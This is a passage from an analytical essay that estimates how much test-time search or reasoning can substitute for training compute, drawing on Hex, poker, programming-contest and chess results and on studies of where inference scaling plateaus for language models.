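The 500-point figure is the gain from ten times as much training compute with search fixed at 64 nodes, not the gain from ten times as much search. To study search, Jones tested 9×9 agents with 1 to 512 nodes and worked out which combinations of training and search reached the same rating. Ten times as much training compute reduced the test-time compute needed for the same rating by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node.

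Together, the two results imply a slope for search. Suppose that the rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each kind of compute:

rating = A × log₁₀(training compute) + B × log₁₀(test-time compute) + constant

Ten times the training compute adds A points. Cutting test-time compute to a fifteenth removes B × log₁₀(15), or 1.176 × B. The rating stays the same, so the two must be equal:

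B = A / 1.176 = 500 / 1.176 ≈ 425 points per tenfold increase

Doubling search then adds 425 × log₁₀(2), or 128 points, close to the 120 points in the random-draw model. An agent that is 400 points short can make up the difference with either 6.3 times as much training compute or 8.7 times as much search.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- Both relationships must be straight lines. Jones's search curves are S-shaped, so 128 points can only describe the steep middle. Nine doublings at that rate, from 1 node to 512, would add 1,152 points, more than half the distance from random to perfect play.
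- Search must help weakly and strongly trained agents equally, because the formula simply adds the two gains.
- The 500 points come from a fit across all board sizes, while the exchange rate comes from the 9×9 board alone.
- The 500 points describe the best agent at each level of training compute. Those agents have different networks, and a node costs more to evaluate in a larger network, so 15 times the compute may not mean 15 times the nodes.

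The inputs are also approximate, but the estimate is fairly stable as long as the straight lines hold. Doubling search adds 154 points with the 600-point slope, and 116 points with the 500-point slope and an exchange rate of 20 instead of 15.

An exchange rate of 15 to 10 compares factors, and these similar factors can represent very different amounts of compute. A network with two layers of 512 neurons can play 9×9 Hex perfectly and takes about 500,000 operations per evaluation. Suppose that its training has used 10¹⁵ operations and it searches 32 nodes per move. Ten times the training would take another 9 × 10¹⁵ operations, once. Fifteen times the search would take another 448 nodes, or about 220 million operations, on every move. If the two gave the same rating, the extra search would use less total compute than the extra training for the first 40 million moves.

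### Do other estimates agree?

Most later estimates concern language models, where test-time compute usually means the text a model generates while working on an answer. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that saving a factor of 10 in training takes 10 to 100 times the test-time compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord turned their range and Jones's result into a single rule:

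effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of test-time compute

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times its usual test-time compute would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 operations. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷ in his example.

In October 2025, he gave another figure, saying that 1,000 times the test-time compute can replace 100 times the training compute. He attributed it to both Jones and Epoch AI, but Jones's rate gives 15², or 225. On a logarithmic scale, 1,000 is the midpoint of Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

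| Estimate | Domain | Test-time compute that replaces 10 times the training | Test-time compute that replaces 100 times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex, 9×9 board | 15 times | 225 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023 | several techniques | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 10,000 times |
| Ord's rule in Forethought | language models | 27 times | 720 times |
| Ord, October 2025 | language models | 32 times | 1,000 times |
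| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | language models | 25 times | 630 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | language models | 14 times | 210 times |

The table extrapolates each rate to both columns, though the rates may not hold over so wide a range. Ord's two rows add no new measurements, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The last two rows come from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which examines whether test-time compute could undermine laws that regulate AI models by their training compute. It groups public test results by training compute and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) generated, then averages the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models trained with more compute needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about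 a tenth as much needed 1.6 million.

He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. Rounding can't explain the gap, because a factor of 25 would require about 2.8 million tokens. Perhaps the factor of 14.4 was mistaken for 1.4 orders of magnitude. The corrected figure is almost the same as Jones's and is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

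That match with Hex is probably a coincidence, because the language-model figure is much less precise than it appears. Each group covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so two models in groups centered a factor of ten apart could differ by anywhere from a factor of 3 to a factor of 32. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate. Some of the smaller models may have learned from the answers of larger ones, and the comparison leaves out the larger models' training compute.

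Counting tokens adds another error, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would be about a third as large, so generating 14.4 times as many tokens with it would take only about 4.5 times as much compute. Many developers now train smaller models than this rule recommends, so the right correction varies.

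The exchange rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which had nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. These results conflict with the assumption behind the Hex calculation and Ord's rule that extra test-time compute is worth the same to every model.

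The estimates above mostly concern the general training that produces a language model. The rate seems to be very different for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices problems and learns from its successes. Ord estimates that tripling test-time compute improves results as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. He inferred this mainly from charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model, whose compute axes had no numbers, and supported it with comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5.

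### When training is the missing ingredient

Search can't keep replacing training compute at the same rate indefinitely. Villalobos and Atkinson describe an L-shaped curve on which training and test-time compute can replace each other only near the corner. Beyond it, adding more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other.

Noam Brown, who built champion poker programs before working on OpenAI's reasoning models, makes the same point about models with too little training. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he says he thinks GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have gained almost nothing from reasoning at length. He compares it to a pigeon, which wouldn't get better at chess even if it thought for a thousand years.

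In Haque's chess endgames, the early Leela network made more mistakes with 1,600 simulations per move than the later one made with no search. This is some evidence against a fixed exchange rate between search and training compute, under which enough search could make up for a network's weaker training.

### Was a short search in poker worth a model 100,000 times larger?

In a 2024 talk at the TED AI conference, Brown also said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This seems to contradict all of the rates above. The Latent Space hosts' notes for their interview with him give a range of 1,000 to 10,000 instead.

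The claim goes back to 2015, when Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University played its program Claudico against four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Claudico used a precomputed strategy and played almost instantly, while the humans sometimes thought for minutes about a difficult decision. It lost by 0.091 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Brown then tested adding search, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Noam Brown*, he recalls that the improvement "dwarfed" the gains from enlarging the precomputed strategy.

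The next program, Libratus, searched during play and beat four professionals in 2017 by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That was 238 thousandths better than Claudico's result, but search was not the only improvement.

In his Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026), Brown shows a chart of scaling in poker and credits it to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), a paper he wrote with Tuomas Sandholm. The paper's experiments can be used to check the claim.

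Poker requires a different kind of search from chess because the players can't see each other's cards. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a coin game. Player 1 sees how the coin landed and can sell it, gaining 50 cents on average if it is heads and losing 50 cents on average if it is tails. Alternatively, she can make Player 2 guess, which wins her a dollar if he is wrong and costs her a dollar if he is right. Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Swapping the two sale values changes his best strategy to 75% heads and 25% tails, even though the guessing game stays the same.

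A poker program therefore can't consider only the current position. It begins with a "blueprint", a precomputed strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. During play, it works out a more detailed strategy for the current situation. That strategy has to cover all the hands either player might hold and fit with the rest of the blueprint.

The simplification is to sort similar situations into buckets and play every situation in a bucket the same way. In these experiments, a larger model is one with more buckets. Brown and Sandholm used shortened versions of hold'em that end after the flop, when three shared cards are on the table, or after the turn, when there are four. They measured exploitability, again in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses than a perfect one would, against an opponent who knows the strategy being played and responds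 perfectly.

| Game | 200 buckets, no search | 2,000 buckets, no search | Largest model, no search | 200 buckets with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flop hold'em, few bet sizes | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Flop hold'em, more bet sizes | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

The last column shows the best of several search methods for the smallest model. In both flop games, the largest model does slightly better without search than the smallest does with it, so search helps the smallest model less than a 150-fold increase in buckets does. Interpolating between the two larger models suggests that search is equivalent to about 140 times as many buckets in the game with few bet sizes and 110 times as many in the other. These figures require no extrapolation and are roughly a thousandth of Brown's.

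In turn hold'em, by contrast, using 100 times as many buckets only halves the exploitability, while search cuts it to a sixth. If every tenfold increase in buckets kept reducing exploitability by the same proportion, matching the search would take about 180,000 times as many. Extrapolating from only the first tenfold increase gives 45,000. Brown probably reached his figure of 100,000 by a similar calculation. All three figures are far beyond the largest model in the paper's experiments, the highest by a factor of more than a thousand.

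It also comes close to the size of the whole game. A player on the turn can face about 55 million card situations for each sequence of bets, or 276,000 for each of the 200 buckets. A model with 276,000 times as many buckets would have one for each situation, so it would lose nothing to grouping. The true figure must therefore be lower than 276,000, and exploitability probably falls faster than the trend as the model approaches that size. The claim is plausible as a rough extrapolation for one simplified poker game, but it isn't a measurement.

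### Why both results can be right

The training equivalent of a search depends on how much training still helps:

training multiplier = 10^(gain from search / gain from ten times the training)

The same search replaces more training when further training helps less. Suppose a search adds 400 points. If ten times the training adds 500 points, as in Hex, the search is worth 6.3 times the training. If training has nearly stopped helping, and ten times as much adds only 80 points, the search is worth 100,000 times the training.

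The differences among the poker games have a similar explanation. Search reduced exploitability by a factor of 5.8 to 9.3 in all three. Using ten times as many buckets reduced it by an average factor of 2.4 to 2.8 in the flop games but only 1.4 in turn hold'em. The smaller benefit of a larger model in turn hold'em, more than any difference in the benefit of search, raised the multiplier from about 100 to 180,000.

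Search also had an easier task in poker than in Hex, because it could distinguish between hands that the blueprint had grouped into the same bucket, restoring information lost in the grouping. Jones's Hex networks always received the full board as input, so search could only improve the assessment of the position.

The scales also aren't comparable. Elo measures results against a particular set of opponents, while exploitability measures results against the worst possible opponent. KataGo's rating was far above any human's, yet it lost nearly every game to a program trained to exploit it. Likewise, a poker strategy with a large weakness can do well against players who never find the weakness. A sixfold reduction in exploitability doesn't correspond to a fixed number of Elo points, so we can't convert Brown's 100,000 into an exchange rate like Jones's.

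Even a literal comparison might not show a contradiction, because the poker program used far more test-time compute than before. At Jones's rate, replacing a 100,000-fold increase in training compute takes about 760,000 times as much test-time compute (15⁵). Twenty seconds of search is about 760,000 times as long as 26 microseconds, which is plausibly about how long a computer takes to look up a stored strategy. Running the search on many processor cores would make the factor larger still. The experiments compare play with and without search but don't vary the search time, so they can't show how much each doubling of it improved play.

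A better search method can reduce both training compute and the compute needed during play, rather than trading one for the other. Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, while its successor Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, looked only a few moves ahead. In *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown puts the cost of training at about $100,000 for Libratus and under $150 for Pluribus. Pluribus also needed only 28 processor cores during play, compared with 1,200 for Libratus.

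These search methods were built for particular games. Brown, then at Meta's FAIR lab, said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* that the methods for poker and Go were "relatively domain specific" and that finding a general way for language models to use extra compute was still an open problem.

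## Do language models gain strength from test-time compute at a similar rate?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model with a general method for using test-time compute. Through reinforcement learning, it had learned to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Along the way it can check a step, find a mistake and try another approach. Longer reasoning takes more tokens, so researchers usually measure test-time compute in tokens. Many developers let users choose how much a model reasons, with settings such as low, medium and high effort.

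A chain of thought resembles a chess player calculating variations in their head. Each step can build on earlier ones, as simulations do in tree search, but no formula decides which alternative the model explores next or for how long. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, language models play chess by pattern recognition and intuition instead of brute-force calculation.

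A language model can also answer the same question many times. These attempts are independent, so they are closer to the random-draw model than to tree search, and the hundredth attempt doesn't build on the first 99. One way to choose the final answer is a vote, in which the most common answer wins. Another is a verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program or a second model that scores answers. Judging results is easier in games, because the rules determine who won.

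The closest match to search in games is an explicit tree, in which the language model proposes next steps and estimates how promising each one is. This requires a list of possible moves, a way to work out the situation after each move, and a reliable estimate of that situation's value. In board games, the rules provide the first two and a model can learn the third. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built such a tree for chess in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, but they say that how to design good value estimates for general conversation is an open question.

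### Programming contests

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, rates competitors on an Elo-like scale that predicts who will finish ahead. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) simulated twelve Codeforces contests. The model o1 reached 1,673, and o1-ioi, a version with extra training on programming, reached 1,807. Discarding every solution that failed the public tests raised o1-ioi's rating to 2,092, and a fuller selection method raised it to 2,214, above 98% of competitors.

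In the fuller method, the model also writes its own test inputs. The program groups solutions that give identical outputs on all these inputs, then ranks the groups, partly with a learned scoring function. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, o1-ioi generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem. OpenAI doesn't state the number for Codeforces. If it was also 10,000, the 407-point gain took 13.3 doublings, or 31 points per doubling. The grading allowed ten submissions per problem, so the rating of 1,807 may already include ten samples. In that case, the number of samples grew only a thousandfold, and each doubling added 41 points.

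OpenAI's next model, o3, reached a Codeforces rating of 2,724 with 1,162 samples per problem. That would put it among the top 200 active competitors, though the best were still much stronger. Much of the rise came from further training. But the paper lists how many of the 1,162 samples solved each of 102 problems, so we can estimate what sampling alone added. Codeforces also rates each problem, roughly at the rating of a competitor who has an even chance of solving it. The table gives the rating at which a competitor would be expected to solve as many problems as o3.

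| How o3 answers | Problems solved, of 102 | Equivalent rating | Elo per doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 46 | 2,110 | – |
| Ten random samples, all submitted | 62 | 2,530 | 125 |
| 1,162 samples, with up to ten chosen by ranking | 73 | 2,830 | 44, compared with ten samples |
| 1,162 samples, all submitted | 79 | 3,000 | 69, compared with ten samples |

The method is rough. It puts the ranked result about 100 points above OpenAI's own figure, which also depends on how human competitors placed, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the absolute values. Over the first ten samples, the gain is almost exactly the 120 points per doubling that the random-draw model predicts. In those rows the contest's own tests check every answer, so any correct solution among the samples counts.

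Beyond ten samples, o3 has to choose which solutions to submit, and the gain drops to about a third. Part of the drop occurs even with perfect selection, because the remaining problems are very hard. o3 failed to solve 23 of them in any of its 1,162 samples. The remaining 170 points of the drop come from imperfect selection on six problems, which o3 solved at least once but failed to submit correctly.

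The loss was larger at the Olympiad, where contestants could submit 50 solutions per problem. Choosing 50 of o1-ioi's solutions at random would have scored 156 points on average. Its selection method scored 213, and submitting all 10,000 solutions would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The selection method therefore gained only 57 of the 206 points available above the random baseline.

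Voting would not solve this problem. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. More samples would still raise the share of problems solved at least once, but not the share answered correctly.

Some models now do part of the checking in their chain of thought. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program for the same problem, slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs. A later version scored 396 on the same Olympiad problems with 50 submissions. The researchers chose these from 1,024 samples by taking the ones that had used the most compute.

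### A language model with a search tree

Schultz and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network with the design of Google's Gemini models, but only on board games written out as text. In a single call, it lists the legal moves in a position and estimates the chance of winning after each one. It also works out the new position after a move, so the tree search can run without a separate chess program to enforce the rules.

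| Simulations per move | Rating | Elo per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| none (one call) | 2,923 | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 10 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 76 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 26 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 52 |

The first hundred simulations add little, probably because one call already gives a value for every legal move. Alsakka's small network also gained slowly at first. From 100 to 2,000 simulations, the language model gains an average of 51 points per doubling, which is typical of a chess network. The full-size network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gained an average of 96 points per doubling, rising from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase added only 41 per doubling.

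Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to search without an outside program. They turned search trees into text and trained the model to write one before choosing a move. In one position, it first ranked a queen move to d6 highest, then explored three moves one step further and found the only winning move, a capture on g6. The model plays better when it writes larger trees, and its trees had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions. A language model can therefore carry out real tree search in its chain of thought, at least after training on examples.

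### Chess at different effort settings

General-purpose language models play much worse, and they first have to keep track of the board. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) gave models three commands, which let them see the position, list the legal moves or make a move. The stronger models then played the engine Dragon, whose lowest level is rated about 250 on chess.com. The gains in the table are calculated from the scores and the average number of tokens per move.

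| Model and effort | Tokens per move | Score against Dragon's lowest level | Elo per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 670 | 10.6% | – |
| o3-mini, medium | 2,338 | 39.5% | 164 |
| o4-mini, low | 680 | 30.3% | – |
| o4-mini, medium | 2,156 | 53.8% | 103 |
| o4-mini, high | 5,695 | 61.1% | 37 |

With fewer than 50 games per setting, these rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for o4-mini's 171-point gain from low to medium effort runs from almost zero to 340 points. The further gain from medium to high effort may not be real. Six of the 33 games at high effort ended because the model took too long to reply, and the 61.1% score excludes them. If they count as losses, the score falls to 50%, slightly below the score at medium effort.

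Part of o3-mini's gain may come from giving valid commands more often rather than from playing better chess. Against an opponent that moved at random, it lost 29% of its games at low effort because it failed to give a valid command. o4-mini made no such errors, so its gain more likely came from better moves. Against the same opponent, it blundered on 11.2% of moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium.

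Running more models in parallel helped much less. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini suggest moves to another copy, which decided what to play. With three copies suggesting moves, the group played slightly better than o4-mini alone at medium effort, and with five it played slightly worse. The deciding copy had no reliable way to tell which move was best, a problem o1-ioi also had at the Olympiad.

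The strongest model that Kolasani and colleagues rated, o3 at low effort, reached 758 points, compared with 611 for the average chess.com player and 2,839 for Magnus Carlsen. Newer models are far stronger. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led an unofficial ranking, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, with 2,243 points, or roughly 2,130 on the FIDE scale. The site sets its scale using engines with known Lichess ratings. It lists several models at more than one effort setting.

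| Model | Effort | Rating | Cost per game | Points per doubling of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | low to high | 188 to 681 | $0.01 to $0.09 | 162 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | medium to high | 623 to 1,963 | $0.26 to $2.19 | 437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | medium to high | 2,037 to 2,178 | $1.13 to $3.95 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low to extra high | 1,225 to 1,495 | $0.50 to $1.56 | 164 |
| GPT-5.5 | low to extra high | 523 to 501 | $0.50 to $4.20 | −7 |

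No game program in the earlier comparisons shows anything like this spread. Chance explains some of it, because each setting has only 17 to 60 games, and the intervals for Gemini 3.1 Pro's two settings overlap. Cost is also a rough measure of compute, and the amounts for the two GPT models are lower limits. But chance can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's 1,340-point gain from about eight times the spending, or GPT-5.5's lack of any gain from a similar increase.

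Fewer illegal moves are a likely reason for the largest jump. In chessbenchllm, a model that gives an illegal move gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. A model that sometimes loses track of the position can therefore have a low rating even if its other moves are good. Gemini 3 Pro's first attempts were legal 95.2% of the time at medium effort and 99.7% at high effort. Chess engines never gain points by making fewer illegal moves, because they have the rules built in.

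Training can also make reasoning unnecessary up to a point. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that answers without a chain of thought, costs about four cents per game and is rated 1,643, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at any effort setting.

We can learn even less about search by comparing different models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranks 39 models by their chess games against each other, on a scale that gives the weakest model zero points. Grok 4.20 Reasoning used 9,265 tokens per turn and scored 663, while Gemini 4 Argon used 2,993 and scored 1,372. The models' training differs so much that the number of tokens doesn't even predict which one is stronger.

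Results in this field also go out of date quickly. *ChessArena* (2026) reports that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates human amateurs. Maia-1100 is rated 1,628 on chessbenchllm's scale, and about twenty of the listed combinations of model and effort level now score higher.

### What a logarithmic axis hides

Most results for language models are percentages of problems solved, often plotted on a chart where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies compute by ten. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord warns that a straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress but means the compute required grows exponentially.

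Ord compares these lines with results from brute force. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues, ran language models up to thousands of times on the same problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. These results also form nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80% of problems solved, then flatten as they approach 100%. OpenAI's chart for o1 therefore can't show whether o1's reasoning uses compute better than repeated guessing does. Ord suspects it does, since o1 would otherwise not have taken so long to develop.

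He would count it as real progress if the line became steeper or levelled off at a higher score. If the line only shifts to the left, reaching any given score takes less compute by a constant factor. His example of a steeper line is alpha-beta pruning, which can halve the exponent in the amount of compute needed to look ahead. Humans are another example, since on a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks, people's scores rose faster with extra time than those of the AI systems.

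In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, at a lower compute setting and 88% at a higher one. Versions of o1 had scored between 8% and 32%. But o3's lower setting used over ten times as much compute as o1's lowest, and its higher setting used over a thousand times as much. The higher setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, a thousand times what an untrained person would charge. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the benchmark's puzzles, and the published chart had no results for o1 and o3 with equal compute, so Ord concluded that the chart was only weak evidence that o3 was a better model.

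He expected the cost of such a score to fall to the human level in about five years, and in six at most. He assumed that better algorithms and cheaper hardware would together cut costs by a factor of four each year. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 98% on the same benchmark at $0.52 per puzzle. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, has verified the result. The cost fell by a factor of nearly 6,000 in about fourteen months, and the score rose.

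This is a poor measure of how much search helps, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is a different model with different training. It does show that a very expensive search can reach a result that a newer model soon matches with little computation. Results as expensive as o3's may also become harder to find. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits a complete run to $10,000, which four puzzles at o3's higher setting would have exceeded.

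### Turning accuracy into odds

To compare percentages with game ratings, we can treat each problem as an opponent that the model either beats or loses to. If the model solves a share p of the problems, its lead over the test is

Elo-like lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

This scale is useful because its points keep the same meaning as compute grows, unlike points of raw score, as *When Agents Slow Down* notes for open-ended tasks. A simple example is OpenAI's results for o1 on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition for school students, which Kolasani and colleagues repeat from OpenAI's announcement.

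| Method | Questions right, of 15 | Odds | Elo-like lead | Elo per doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 11.1 | 2.8 to 1 | 182 | – |
| Vote among 64 samples | 12.5 | 5 to 1 | 280 | 16 |
| Best of 1,000 samples, by a learned scorer | 13.9 | 12.6 to 1 | 441 | 26 |

Both rates in the last column compare the method with a single sample. By the same conversion, o3's rise from 76% to 88% on ARC-AGI equals 146 points. The higher score took roughly 100 times as much compute, so each doubling of compute added about 22 points.

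These rates are well below the 40 to 240 points that most game programs gain per doubling, partly because the conversion treats all problems as equally hard. Real tests contain easy problems that the model always solves and others that it almost never solves, and extra samples barely change the results on either group.

On Codeforces, o3's rise from 46 to 62 solved problems is worth 112 points, or 34 per doubling, if we convert only the totals and ignore the problems' ratings. Including the ratings gives 125 points per doubling, almost four times as much. The AIME and ARC-AGI figures also come from totals alone, so they are probably too low.

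The conversion also assumes that every failure is avoidable, although a test may contain faulty questions that no amount of compute can answer. It leaves out the compute used by the scorer that picks among 1,000 answers. It also rates the model against the test rather than against people, so a lead of 441 points doesn't show how o1 compares with humans.

### Has anyone measured the multiplier from human to superhuman?

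No published study has measured this multiplier for a general-purpose language model. Tests scored in percent can't measure it, because even a perfect score doesn't show that a model is stronger than the best human. For example, if a student answers all 15 AIME questions correctly, no model can score higher. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was below the best humans at Codeforces even with more than a thousand samples per problem, so its results don't extend to superhuman performance.

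In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated rating of 2,130 is about 750 points below Carlsen's record of 2,882. If Gemini 4 Carbon gained 162 points per doubling of compute, as gpt-oss-120b did, it would need 25 times as much compute to match him. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 78 points, it would need 780 times as much, and at GPT-5.5's rate, no amount would be enough. None of these rates was measured on Gemini 4 Carbon, and its rating at high effort is based on a single game, which it lost.

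The chess model of Schultz and colleagues comes closest to a real measurement. If its ratings are accurate, it needs no search to match Carlsen, because it already rates 2,923 with one call. But Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings aren't accurate. The ratings depend on Stockfish's CCRL ratings in fast games, and the model is too slow to play at that speed. If CCRL ratings are 200 points above the human scale, as Regan's comparison suggests, the model needs about 240 simulations to match Carlsen.

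It would need another 382 points to score 90% against him. Its gain of 51 points per doubling would have to continue up to about 64,000 simulations per move, 32 times the largest search in the experiments. Even then, the result would apply to a model that can only play board games. It has the same design as a general-purpose language model, but its training and search are much closer to those of Leela or AlphaZero.

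## How far does extra test-time compute keep helping?

The estimate of 64,000 simulations for the board-game model assumes that gains continue at the measured rate for five more doublings. If they stop after two, the formula still gives a multiplier, but no amount of test-time compute will get the model to the target.

### When more search repeats the same mistake

Gains from extra search have to stop near perfect play. They can also stop much earlier, because averaging many simulations doesn't cancel an error that the network repeats throughout a branch of the search tree, such as overrating a certain formation of stones.

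In an invented example, move A has a 5 percentage point higher chance of winning than move B. Each visit measures this difference with a random error of typically 20 points, and the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The visits also share an error in favor of B, which averaging doesn't reduce. This shared error is 3 points in 90% of positions and 8 points in the other 10%.

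| Visits | Chooses A when the shared error is 3 points | Chooses A when it is 8 points | Chooses A overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 44% | 53% |
| 25 | 69% | 23% | 64% |
| 100 | 84% | 7% | 76% |
| 400 | 98% | 0% | 88% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 6,400 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Overall play improves up to 1,600 visits and then stays at 90%. In positions with the large shared error, search makes the choice of move worse from the start. KataGo similarly settled on a losing move in one of Husna and Müller's endgame puzzles.

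A real search also looks further ahead as it grows and may get past the shared error, so a curve that is flat for several doublings may rise again later. Researchers can test whether the program has reached perfect play by substituting a better network. If the new version plays better with the same number of visits, the old one still had room to improve.

### Three limits for language models

Language models repeat their errors too. A model that misreads a question will often misread it again, and may miss the mistake when it checks its own answer. A failed software test, by contrast, gives it new information.

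In *More compute, more capability*, a report on its 2026 experiments, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

The second limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. AISI's technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), describes budgets of up to 30 million tokens per attempt, 150 times the smallest context window among the models tested. To keep an agent going, the software has the model summarize its earlier steps whenever the context exceeds 130,000 tokens and replaces them with the summary.

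The model can no longer use anything that the summary leaves out. If a summary omits the instruction not to edit a certain file, the agent may spend millions more tokens on a solution that the user can't accept. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies how systems drop such side constraints when they shorten the context. It compares six methods, from cutting off older text to having a language model summarize it.

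The third limit comes from training. A model that has only practiced reasoning for up to 100,000 tokens may not use a million effectively. It may stop early or keep returning to an answer it has already tried. To limit such loops, AISI's researchers used a second model to end an attempt after three or more consecutive submissions with the same meaning.

### Ruiloba Portilla's comparison across models

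Ruiloba Portilla looked for plateaus in public results from four tests: GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the results by the number of tokens generated into eight bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, then averaged the ten highest scores in each band. He repeated the analysis for models released in each half-year.

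Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, but extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every half-year. Beyond some token budget, the average score stopped rising or fell. The budget that gave the highest score has generally grown over time, except on the long-document test. Below that budget, the rate of gain followed no consistent trend across the four tests.

A score can have diminishing returns without reaching a plateau, as when it rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The evidence for a limit is that the averages flatten, but the bands contain different models, which seriously weakens that evidence.

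Suppose model A scores 80% using 10,000 tokens per question and would score 85% with 100,000. Model B scores 78% using 100,000 tokens and would score 70% with 10,000. Both models benefit from extra tokens, but a chart of their actual scores against tokens used shows a fall from 80% to 78%.

The averaging adds another distortion. In the comparison by half-year, Ruiloba Portilla kept every band with at least four results, so the "top ten" in a band of six includes even the weakest result, while in a crowded band it includes only the best. If few models use very large budgets, this alone can make the curve bend down at the right. The growth in the useful budget is also uncertain, because each value is the token count of a single top-scoring result. If the best new model happens to write long answers, the useful budget appears to grow even if the model didn't need all those tokens.

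The budgets are also small. The 1.6 million tokens his less-trained models needed on GPQA Diamond were for all 198 questions, or about 8,000 tokens per question. He also acknowledges that the analysis leaves out repeated sampling. He concludes that there is a limit to what test-time compute can add for a given amount of training compute. His data support such a limit for single answers at the settings developers offered, but they can't rule out further gains from a thousand times as many tokens.

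### Gains beyond the range of training

A plateau at ordinary settings may only reflect how developers trained the model. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, James Tillman (2026) explains that some methods improve results only up to the largest amount of compute per task that the model used in training. Others keep improving results beyond that amount, which he calls compute extrapolation. The distinction applies to any method learned in training, such as longer chains of thought or larger teams of cooperating agents.

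A single unusually long training task shouldn't define the limit, because the model can't have learned much from it. Tillman therefore sets the limit, N, so that tasks using at most N operations each account for 99% of all the training compute. His own example shows that this doesn't always exclude the outlier. He imagines a training run in which every task uses 10¹⁷ operations except one, which uses 10²¹. The long task uses as much compute as 10,000 ordinary ones, so it makes up more than 1% of the total and still sets the limit, unless the run has at least about a million ordinary tasks.

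Tillman describes compute extrapolation with two measures. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The *slope* compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend predicts. If f is a curve fitted to the results below N, performance with a larger amount of compute C is

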